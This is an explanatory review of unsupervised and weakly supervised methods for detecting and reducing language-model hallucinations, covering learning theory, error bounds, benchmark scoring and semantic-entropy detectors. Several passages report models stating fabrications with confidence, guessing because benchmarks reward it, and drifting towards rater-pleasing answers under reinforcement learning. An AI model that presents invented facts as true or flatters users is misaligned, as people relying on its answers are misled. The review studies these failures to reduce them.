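# Unsupervised and weakly supervised learning for reducing hallucinations in language models

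## What a hallucination is and what counts as a label

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact without signalling doubt. A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, which text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked all three, "What does PGGB stand for?" A correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, a film and television body, but all three hallucinated. DeepSeek's answer began "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials do not match PGGB.

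The standard remedy is supervision, in which developers train the model on statements that a person or a trusted source has marked as true or false. These marks are called truth labels. Careful truth labels are slow and expensive to make, so researchers look for methods that need few or none. An unsupervised method learns from data without truth labels. A weakly supervised method learns from cheap, noisy or indirect labels instead of careful ones.

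To correct DeepSeek's answer, a training team must at a minimum know that "Perfect Guard Group Buy" is false. This is hard to check because an acronym can have several expansions, and the checker has to rule out any obscure company or scheme of that name. Knowing the answer is false lets the team make it less probable, but doesn't rule out the countless other wrong expansions or identify the Production Guild as the right one. If the team wants the model to say "I don't know" instead, it needs to know how often the model gets questions like this one right. Training the model to give the right answer requires either that answer or some way to draw it out of the model.

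Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test for whether a model that answered a question wrongly can still produce the right answer. They rephrase the question about ten times without adding hints and check whether any version gets the correct answer. If one does, the error is recoverable, and a change of prompt or sampling settings may fix it. If none does, the model probably needs outside information. When they re-evaluated 14 published methods, the ones meant to reduce errors worked far better on recoverable errors. The test requires the correct answer, so it is more useful to researchers sorting errors on a benchmark than to a team without labels.

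### How training produces the answer

Pretraining, one stage of building a language model, uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model's internal numbers so that the words that actually come next receive higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text isn't labeled true or false; the model gets only examples of fluent language. "Perfect Guard Group Buy" has the right initials and sounds like a name, and pretraining alone does little to raise the probability of a real name above it when the real name rarely appears in the text.

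Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, usually prompts paired with the responses developers want. The model learns to imitate those responses, including "I don't know" if the examples contain it.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from an answer key, a human rater, a second model or the model's own probabilities. Many developers use human preferences, but raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists among the sources of hallucination. A preference label therefore does not establish that a response is true. If the reward favours length and confidence over accuracy, training moves the model towards detailed fabrication, according to *On the Fundamental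 Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

Reinforcement learning can also worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a chart of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which confidence tracks accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning. This matters for any method that uses a model's confidence as a stand-in for truth.

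### False about the world, or unfaithful to a text

Some errors are false statements about the world, such as "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah." Others misrepresent a text that the user has supplied. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a passage stating that plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems. Asked what harms the passage describes, a model answers that plastic pollution disrupts recycling in cities. Even if that is true, the answer is unfaithful to the passage, which doesn't say it.

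The same sentence can pass one check and fail the other. Alansari and Luqman also describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. That may well be accurate, but the reference text in their example does not mention it. Before anyone can label the sentence, somebody must decide what it has to agree with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) breaks this decision into three parts: a reference world that fixes what is true, the portion of that world available to the model, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. In summarisation, the document is the reference world, all of it is available to the model, and it takes precedence over any conflicting source. For PGGB, the reference world is everything that anyone has ever abbreviated that way, and the model has only what it retained from training.

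Checking a summary requires only its source document, but no fixed set of documents is enough to check every claim about the world. A method that makes summaries more faithful to their sources may not make answers to open-ended questions any more accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether a wrong answer is still a hallucination if it expresses doubt. "Possibly Perfect Guard Group Buy, but I'm not sure" is as wrong as what DeepSeek wrote, but the reader can see that it needs checking. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would not count it as a hallucination, and neither would Kim and colleagues, but Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include any factually incorrect output. Doubt is only useful if it varies from answer to answer because, as Yona and colleagues note, a model that hedges everything gives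 the reader no idea which answers to check. The extreme form of doubt is abstention, where the model declines to answer or says that it does not know.

### Degrees of supervision

Between careful truth labels and no labels at all lie several cheaper sources of information. The PGGB question can illustrate each of them.

| Source of the signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Ask the question ten times and measure how much the answers differ | A model can repeat the same wrong answer |
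| The model's own outputs | Take the most frequent of the ten answers, treat it as correct and train on it | Training reinforces whatever the model already prefers |
| Automatic checks against retrieved text | Search for the proposed name and have a program judge whether a passage supports it | The search may miss the right passage or find a bad one |
| Labels on easier questions | Train on marked answers about well-known acronyms, then apply the result to obscure ones | What works on familiar facts may not carry over |
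| Human truth labels | A person confirms the name with the organisation | Time and expense |

Kalai and colleagues give a real example of the first row in their 2025 paper. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Even without knowing the birthday, anyone can tell from the disagreement that at least two of those dates are wrong. In fact all three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to show that.

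The pseudo-label in the second row is a label that a model or a rule produces and that training then treats as correct. A method is still unsupervised if the model derives pseudo-labels from its own answers, because these add no outside information about truth. It becomes weakly supervised when the pseudo-labels come from a search result or a reference database, which adds some outside information. Checking claims this way avoids human labour, but every claim still needs its own search and judgement.

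Labels on easier questions are accurate for those questions, but a classifier trained on them may not transfer to harder ones. For example, models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear often in pretraining text. A classifier trained on capitals may therefore learn to detect familiarity, and fail when the model is fluent about something it has hardly seen. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers trained to detect truth from a model's internal state generalised poorly.

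Designers can also get exact labels automatically by inventing the facts. In *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial environments, a program holds the complete state of each environment and can mark any statement about it as true or false. The best of a dozen models made almost no errors about what they had directly observed, but they still made errors in remembering and in working out what would happen next. No program can hold the complete state of the real world, so this method works for testing and for narrow training tasks but does not replace truth labels about people, medicine or law.

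### Why truth labels are hard to scale

A short question with one right answer needs to be labeled only once, because the same label can be used to grade any number of models. The SimpleQA benchmark provides a reusable answer key for 4,326 factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides another for 6,000 questions on 42 topics, with the questions taken from authoritative academic and industry sources.

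Long answers have no such key. A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of separate claims, and a checker has to look at every one. If each claim takes five minutes and an answer has 30 claims, one answer takes two and a half hours, and 10,000 answers take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the model keeps writing new answers with new claims that the existing labels do not cover.

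Labeling answers in many subjects also requires experts. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, PhD experts reach 65% accuracy and skilled non-experts only 34%, even with web access, according to the catalogue that accompanies Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. An ordinary annotator with a search engine would get most of these labels wrong, and experts would get about a third wrong.

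Labels can also go out of date. After an organisation appoints a new chief executive, a model trained on the old name learns a wrong answer. For some questions, no available person can supply a label. Kalai and colleagues mention birthdays that nobody has made public. Yona and colleagues worry about answers so sophisticated that the people who asked can no longer check them, which they expect to become more common as models improve.

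### Detecting, abstaining and answering correctly

Reducing hallucinations can mean detecting errors, getting the model to abstain, or making more answers correct. Papers do not always distinguish these meanings.

A detector gives each answer a score that should be higher when the answer is wrong. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, most values on realistic factual questions fell between 0.70 and 0.85. A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC. For example, a model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

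Detecting a likely hallucination does not change the answer. To turn a detector into abstention, a developer picks a threshold and withholds every answer that scores above it, but an imperfect detector also withholds correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75 of 100 questions right, with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers, or 39 of the 75. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of correct answers withheld was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

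Real models show the same pattern. In their 2026 paper Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed; if they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The procedure uses no truth labels. The published scores imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

| Model | Normal: right / wrong / no answer | With agreement check: right / wrong / no answer |
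|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers, which is a large improvement for anyone who might have relied on one, but it also gave seven fewer right answers. None of the four models answered more questions correctly. The share of GPT-5's answers that were right still rose from 53% to 75%, so a paper that reported only this share could give the impression that the model knew more than before.

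Kalai and colleagues also tried to raise the number of correct answers. They told the models that wrong answers carried no penalty, and had each model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This produced one or two more correct answers per 100 than giving a single answer under the same instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 gained more from the instruction alone, going from 37 correct to 46, presumably because it had been withholding correct answers.

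Because these quantities can change independently, a single score may not show which of them changed. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA: o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got about two more questions right and two more wrong per 100 than Claude Fable 5 on the original AA-Omniscience, so its net score did not change.

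The "hallucination rate" on that benchmark is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. On the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score of 67 implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, so its hallucination rate is nearly 60%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, among the lowest that Artificial Analysis has measured. A model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question it would have got wrong, even if it can answer very few correctly.

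## What theory says can be learned without labelled errors

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program that reads only true statements can learn to tell whether a language model hallucinates. They model the question as a game.

The game starts with a list of possible worlds. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. An adversary picks the real world from the list without telling the detector which it is, then reads out its true statements one at a time. The adversary may choose any order and repeat statements, but must eventually read out every true statement. The adversary also picks the set of statements that the language model can produce.

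After each statement, the detector may check whether particular statements belong to particular worlds on the list and whether the model can produce them. It then judges either that everything the model can produce is true or that the model hallucinates. The detector succeeds if it makes only finitely many wrong judgments, whatever the adversary does.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when a learner could use the same true statements to work out which world is the real one. E. Mark Gold introduced the learner's problem in 1967 as language identification in the limit, where a "language" is a set of strings. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) points out that a learner can reach the right world without being able to tell that it has. Likewise, even if a detector succeeds, it may never be possible to tell that its current verdict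 is final.

A learner is easy to turn into a detector. The learner eventually settles on the real world, and the detector checks the model's statements against that world, covering one more possible statement at each step. If the model can produce a falsehood, the check reaches it after finitely many steps.

A learner can be built from a detector by treating each world on the list as if it were a language model's output. The learner discards any world that lacks a statement the learner has already received, and the detector flags any world that contains a falsehood. The learner picks the earliest world on the list that passes both checks, and eventually this is the real one.

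The learner needs the detector to rule out guesses that contain every true statement and some false ones, because no true statement will ever contradict them. If a guess leaves out a true statement, the learner can discover the mistake without the detector, because the adversary must eventually present that statement.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which lists of worlds allow identification. Each world needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller world inside it contains in full. Once the learner has heard the whole tell-tale, it can guess that world without the risk of choosing one larger than the true one. Few interesting lists meet this condition. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) gives the regular languages, the sets of strings that simple search patterns describe, as an example that fails. The tell-tales must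 also be computable so that the learner can find them.

### An impossible case

A small example shows how detection fails. All possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In World n, statements 1 to n are true and all later ones are false. There is one such world for every n, plus a World ∞ in which every statement is true. The language model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in every numbered world but not in World ∞.

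Suppose that somebody has a detector that works on this list. The adversary can defeat it as follows:

1. Read out new statements in order, at least one, until the detector's verdict is "no hallucination". This has to happen, because if the adversary went on forever, every statement would come up. The real world would be World ∞, and "no hallucination" would be the right verdict.
2. Call the latest statement n, and repeat it until the verdict is "hallucinates". This has to happen too, because with endless repetition the adversary would have read out exactly the truths of World n, where the model does hallucinate.
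3. Return to step 1, starting from statement n + 1.

Each round takes finitely many steps and reveals at least one new statement, so over infinitely many rounds every statement comes up. The real world is therefore World ∞, where the model never hallucinates, and the detector fails because it has given the verdict "hallucinates" infinitely many times. If the detector gets stuck on one verdict, it also fails, because the adversary stays in that step forever and the verdict remains wrong. In Angluin's terms, World ∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of statements has a highest number m, and World m contains the whole set.

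If somebody labels statement 50 as false, this shows that the model hallucinates, because it can produce statement 50, and no later information can change that. A detector can therefore start with the verdict "no hallucination" and switch permanently when it receives such a label. In World ∞ it never receives one, so it keeps its first verdict, which is correct.

Detection can be possible even with infinitely many worlds on the list. Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their game with an example in which the true statements of world i are i, 2i, 3i and so on. This case is easy because the smallest number in world i is i, so the smallest number heard so far eventually identifies the world. They mistakenly describe the case as impossible, but the error does not affect their theorem.

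### How far the result reaches

A detector can still fail when its training text is drawn at random, rather than chosen by an adversary who times each statement to confuse it. Real training text does not come from such an adversary. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, consider learners that receive true statements at random from a distribution they do not know. If a list of worlds fails Angluin's condition, then for every learner there is some distribution under which, with probability at least one third, the learner names a wrong world infinitely often.

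Some true statements may be extremely rare. If a detector knew that every true statement had at least a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw, a statement's absence after a hundred million draws would be strong evidence that it was false, but true statements in real text have no guaranteed minimum probability.

The game is also strict, because even one falsehood among infinitely many statements counts as hallucination. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell when the share of falsehoods exceeds some threshold. The numbered worlds show that no detector can do this in general. In World n, all but n of the model's infinitely many statements are false, and in World ∞ none are. The same adversary therefore defeats even a detector that only has to tell a 0% share of falsehoods from a 100% share. Letting a learner name several worlds at once does not always help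 either. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) gives a list of worlds on which a learner fails even with two guesses at every step.

The impossibility result concerns verdicts on a model's whole output and does not apply to judging statements one at a time. A detector could call each statement false until it appears among the true examples it is given, and true from then on. Its verdict on any given statement would change at most once and end up correct, without any labelled falsehoods. Such a detector is useless, because at any point it rejects every true statement it has not yet been given. Most practical detectors score single answers and tolerate some mistakes, and the result does not settle how well they can do.

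The game also leaves out most of what practical detectors use. It represents the model only as a set of statements, without how probable each one is, how much repeated answers disagree, or what happens inside the network. Karbasi and colleagues therefore limit their negative conclusion to detectors without additional assumptions or signals. Experiments have to determine whether those signals carry enough information about truth.

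The negative result is also more convincing because the detector's data contains no errors and the model receives no prompts, so neither noisy data nor difficult prompts can explain the failure. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) reviews decades of work on identification from streams with false or missing examples, including one model that allows infinitely many inaccuracies but controls their density.

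Real answers have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and identification is always possible when the list of worlds is finite. If the numbered statements stopped at a trillion, a detector could output "hallucinates" until statement one trillion appeared. Detection is therefore possible in principle, but the wait may be far too long to be useful.

### Where labelled falsehoods can come from

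Detection becomes possible for every countable list of worlds when the detector also sees labelled falsehoods. In this version of the game, the adversary presents every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector checks whether the model can produce any of the statements labelled false so far. If the model can produce a falsehood, the adversary eventually presents it and the detector finds it.

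Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for expert feedback, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, but their proof supports a narrower conclusion. The detector does not use the list of worlds or learn anything general about truth. It only checks whether the model's statements appear in a list of falsehoods that will eventually be complete. The proof also does not depend on who makes the labels. A calculator or a program that checks claims against retrieved text would do as well as an expert, if its labels are correct and cover the falsehoods the model produces.

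This detector needs both conditions to hold. If a labeller marks a true statement as false and a truthful model can produce it, the detector will permanently classify that model as hallucinating. If an automatic check never covers legal citations, the detector will never flag a model that invents only legal citations. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs and whether it still works when some labels are wrong.

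Some true statements show that others are false. A person has only one birthday, so a document that gives the right date also rules out the other 364. A detector could wait for documents that contradict the model's dates. If any of those dates is wrong, a contradiction will eventually appear, so nobody has to label falsehoods. The acronym PGGB is harder because finding one correct expansion does not rule out the others. Even for birthdays, the detector can catch an error only after the right date appears, and many dates never appear in a finite body of text.

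### Facts seen once

Facts missing from the training text also set a minimum error rate for pretrained models. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive this minimum for training text that contains no errors. They consider facts that no rule predicts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday.

The first step is to estimate how much the text leaves out. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If any one of these 200 were removed, the rest of the text would not contain that person's birthday. One mention in five therefore adds a person the other mentions don't cover, so the next mention has about a one-in-five chance of concerning somebody new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

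The second step uses calibration, which here means that the model's probabilities match how often statements occur in text. If a fifth of new birthday statements are about people the training text does not cover, a calibrated model puts about a fifth of its probability on such statements. It cannot distinguish the right dates from the wrong ones, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that fifth falls on false statements.

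Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. They assume that each document states at most one such fact and that the statements missing from the text are, on average, equally likely to be true. If somebody eats the same lunch every day, the second assumption fails, and a model can learn the habit and make fewer errors.

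For lunches, the third term is tiny because there are far more false combinations of person, day, food and place than true ones. For birthdays, it is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting that from 0.2 gives a negative number, so the formula guarantees nothing about birthdays at this level of confidence.

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues give a sharper version that also allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer. With the same 99% probability,

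error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, W is the number of possible wrong answers, and δ measures miscalibration. For a billion birthday examples with s = 0.2, W = 364 and δ = 0, the floor on the error rate is 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19%. The same theorem provides an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20%, so the floor is close to the lowest rate a calibrated model can achieve. With a million examples, the term containing N grows from 0.0050 to 0.118 and the floor drops below 8%.

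Kalai and colleagues derive this from a general link between writing true statements and recognising them. If there are T true statements and F false ones, the model can be used as a classifier that accepts statements to which it gives a probability above 1/F and rejects the rest. They test this classifier on an even mix of true statements from the training distribution and false statements picked at random. The model's error rate when writing is at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus T/F, minus δ.

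The proof is short. The judge accepts a false statement only when the model gives it a probability above 1/F, so the share of falsehoods accepted is no larger than the total probability the model gives those falsehoods. The judge rejects a true statement when the model gives it a probability of 1/F or less. By calibration, the share of statements with probabilities this low in real text differs from their share in the model's output by at most δ. True statements contribute at most T/F to the latter share, and false statements make up the rest. The rates of the two kinds of mistake therefore add up to at most the model's error rate plus T/F plus δ. Because the test is an even mix of true and false statements, this sum is twice the judge's error rate.

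If nothing in the training text separates true statements from false ones, the judge does no better than chance and is wrong half the time. The model's error rate on such statements then approaches 100%.

The link also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found one. A better model removes this error, but no improvement to a model's design will recover a birthday missing from the training text.

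The minimum hallucination rate set by facts seen once in training does not apply to facts that appear many times or follow a rule. Kalai and Vempala note that a published article is usually listed in several places, such as its authors' CVs and various indexes. There is therefore no statistical reason for models to make up references, although they notoriously do. Those errors must have other causes, such as limited model capacity, and looking references up in a database could prevent them.

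In these results, a "true" statement need not be correct. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, is anything that the source of the training documents can contain. By that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia does not hallucinate when it repeats one of Wikipedia's errors, but it does when it makes a correct statement that Wikipedia lacks.

### Abstention and the reward for guessing

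A model can get below the floor by abstaining. Suppose the birthday model keeps answering about the people in its training text and says "I don't know" about everyone else. Its error rate is then zero, but its output no longer matches real text, where a fifth of birthday statements give dates for new people. This raises δ to about 0.2 and removes the floor. Kalai and colleagues describe an even simpler system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

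To abstain in this way, a model needs to register which birthdays appeared in its training text. Because the text itself contains this information, the model can in principle learn to abstain without truth labels. Abstaining reduces the number of wrong answers but does not increase the number of correct ones.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday, scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit at most. Reinforcement learning also favors guessing if abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer,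 even when the reward comes from the model itself.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, a model that is right with probability p earns an average of p − 3(1 − p) points by answering. This is positive only when p is above 75%. In their 2026 paper, they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a stated penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The models still guessed too often, so stating the penalty is not enough to produce good abstention. The agreement check, which abstains when a model's two answers conflict, improved every model's score at every penalty.

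The argument establishes that common tests reward guessing. It does not measure how much of the hallucination in current models comes from that reward.

### Breadth against hallucination

A model can also avoid errors by sticking to safe statements. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan changed Gold's game so that the learner has to produce new true statements instead of naming the real world. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of worlds in which each world has infinitely many truths. After some finite time, their algorithm produces only new true statements, even if it can never identify the real world.

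A variation on the numbered worlds shows that avoiding errors can mean missing many truths. All even-numbered statements are true in every world. The odd-numbered ones are true up to a limit that differs from world to world, except in one world where they are all true. An algorithm that produces only even-numbered statements never makes an error. It can't safely go beyond the highest odd-numbered statement it has been shown, because an adversary who reveals the odd ones slowly can keep it from ever learning whether the true ones have a limit. If they are all true, the algorithm misses half of the truths.

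Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If a list of worlds fails Angluin's condition, no algorithm in a broad class that includes models writing one token at a time can eventually produce all the remaining truths and no falsehoods. If it also receives labelled falsehoods, an algorithm can do both for every countable list. Labels are still needed when the algorithm is allowed to miss a finite number of truths, at least for algorithms whose output eventually stops changing. The agreement check has a similar trade-off, since it withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones.

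The prospects are better if covering a fixed share of the truths is enough. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Fan Wei found an algorithm that, for every countable list, eventually covers at least half of the truths and makes no errors after some finite time. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary may read out the other half first, and repeating a statement already heard doesn't count.

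Panigrahi and colleagues allow the algorithm to keep making errors forever, at a limited rate. For some uncountable collections of worlds, this makes generation possible when it would otherwise be impossible. But they also construct a collection for which an algorithm can eventually stop making errors while covering only a vanishing share of the truths, and no amount of permitted hallucination guarantees a larger share. Both results are some way from practice because they need uncountable collections, and there are only countably many worlds that a computer program could check.

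Their distinction between errors per answer and errors per distinct statement is more practical. An algorithm that repeats one true statement 990 times and adds ten different falsehoods is wrong in only 1% of its answers, even though ten of its eleven distinct statements are false.

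## Detecting errors by comparing a model's answers

Karbasi and colleagues' game leaves out how much a model's answers vary when someone asks it the same question several times. A language model draws each next piece of text at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. If the training text stated a fact often, the model usually puts most of its probability on that fact and gives the same answer each time. If the fact hardly appeared, the model spreads its probability over many plausible answers and gives different ones, so disagreement among the answers suggests that the model is guessing.

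*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) turned this idea into the first hallucination detector for general language model text. The detector collects several more responses to the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original by how well the new responses support it. The new responses tend to omit or contradict invented details. On 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people, the detector beat several other methods, including some that read the model's probabilities. The best version has a language model compare every sentence with every new response, so a ten-sentence passage with ten new responses needs 100 comparisons. The detector also gives each sentence a single score, even if the sentence combines a true claim with a false one.

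### Semantic entropy

Answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer to the same question, but a program that compares text counts two. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead measured how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Their procedure has three steps:

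1. Ask the model the question several times, typically ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other. A language model judges this with the question in view, because the bare word "Paris" entails nothing on its own.
3. Find the share p of answers in each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

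Suppose that a model answers the PGGB question ten times. Five answers mean the Production Guild of Great Britain, three mean Perfect Guard Group Buy and two mean Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value. Ten answers with one meaning give 0. If all ten are "Perfect Guard Group Buy", the entropy is still 0, exactly as it would be for a model that gave the right name ten times.

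This calculation only counts answers, so it works even when a model's text is the only output available. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two versions performed about equally well.

The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when BSkyB's digital service launched, some answers gave only the year 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers landed in different groups and a correct answer looked like a guess.

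The main experiment tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and elementary arithmetic. The models answered without accompanying passages. Averaged over the 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wording. P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, reached 0.698. A classifier trained on labelled right and wrong answers reached 0.687 and did worse on kinds of questions it had not trained on.

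For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the biographies into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Measuring the entropy of those answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

Farquhar and colleagues built the method for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. They warn that it does not help with errors that a model learned from false text and repeats every time. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that recur under every phrasing.

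Later tests have given very different scores. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, SelfCheckGPT-style checks scored 0.579, and a combination of 31 measures scored 0.825. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) tested semantic entropy with Llama-3-8B and measured 0.90 on arithmetic problems but 0.67 on general-knowledge questions.

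A better formula is unlikely to raise these scores much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) used truth labels to train a network to find the best way to predict errors from pairwise comparisons of a model's answers. The best existing formulas nearly matched the network's AUROC, so the limit is how much the answers reveal about errors.

### The cost of repeated sampling

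Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding Memories* that checking an answer this way takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as producing it. Much of that computation is redundant, because two answers that begin "The capital of Brazil is" need identical calculations up to that point. Their method stores the first set of calculations and reuses it. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, more than 70% of answer pairs shared an opening, and the shared openings made up more than 25% of the words. The method also reduces randomness in the choice of words that carry little of the answer, so more openings match. It made sampling up to three times as fast without lowering AUROC.

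Taking fewer samples also saves computation. Xue and colleagues note that the benefit of extra samples levels off after about three to five, although most studies use ten. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) proves that a rule that uses prior information about how answers are usually distributed can, on average, stop sampling sooner than a rule without it.

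Once trained, semantic entropy probes do not require resampling. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, and this kind predicts semantic entropy from a single pass. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to 2024 work by Kossen and colleagues. Training a probe to predict semantic entropy does not teach it to flag errors that entropy misses.

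### Errors that repeat

A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that for about 12% of Llama-3-8B's hallucinations on one set of questions, all ten sampled answers were identical, so their semantic entropy was zero.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these self-consistent errors separately. They took the model's most probable answer to each question and used a judge model to find the wrong ones. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples. If all 15 meant the same as the original, they classed the error as self-consistent, and otherwise as inconsistent. They built two test sets for each model, one for each kind of error, and included an equal number of correct answers in each.

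The table gives the range of AUROC across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

| Detector | Truth labels for training | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | No | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | No | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
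| Probe trained on the other set of questions | Yes | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same set | Yes | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was the best label-free method at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones, where it averaged 0.46. It can fall below chance because every self-consistent error has an entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary a little and are therefore rated more likely to be wrong.

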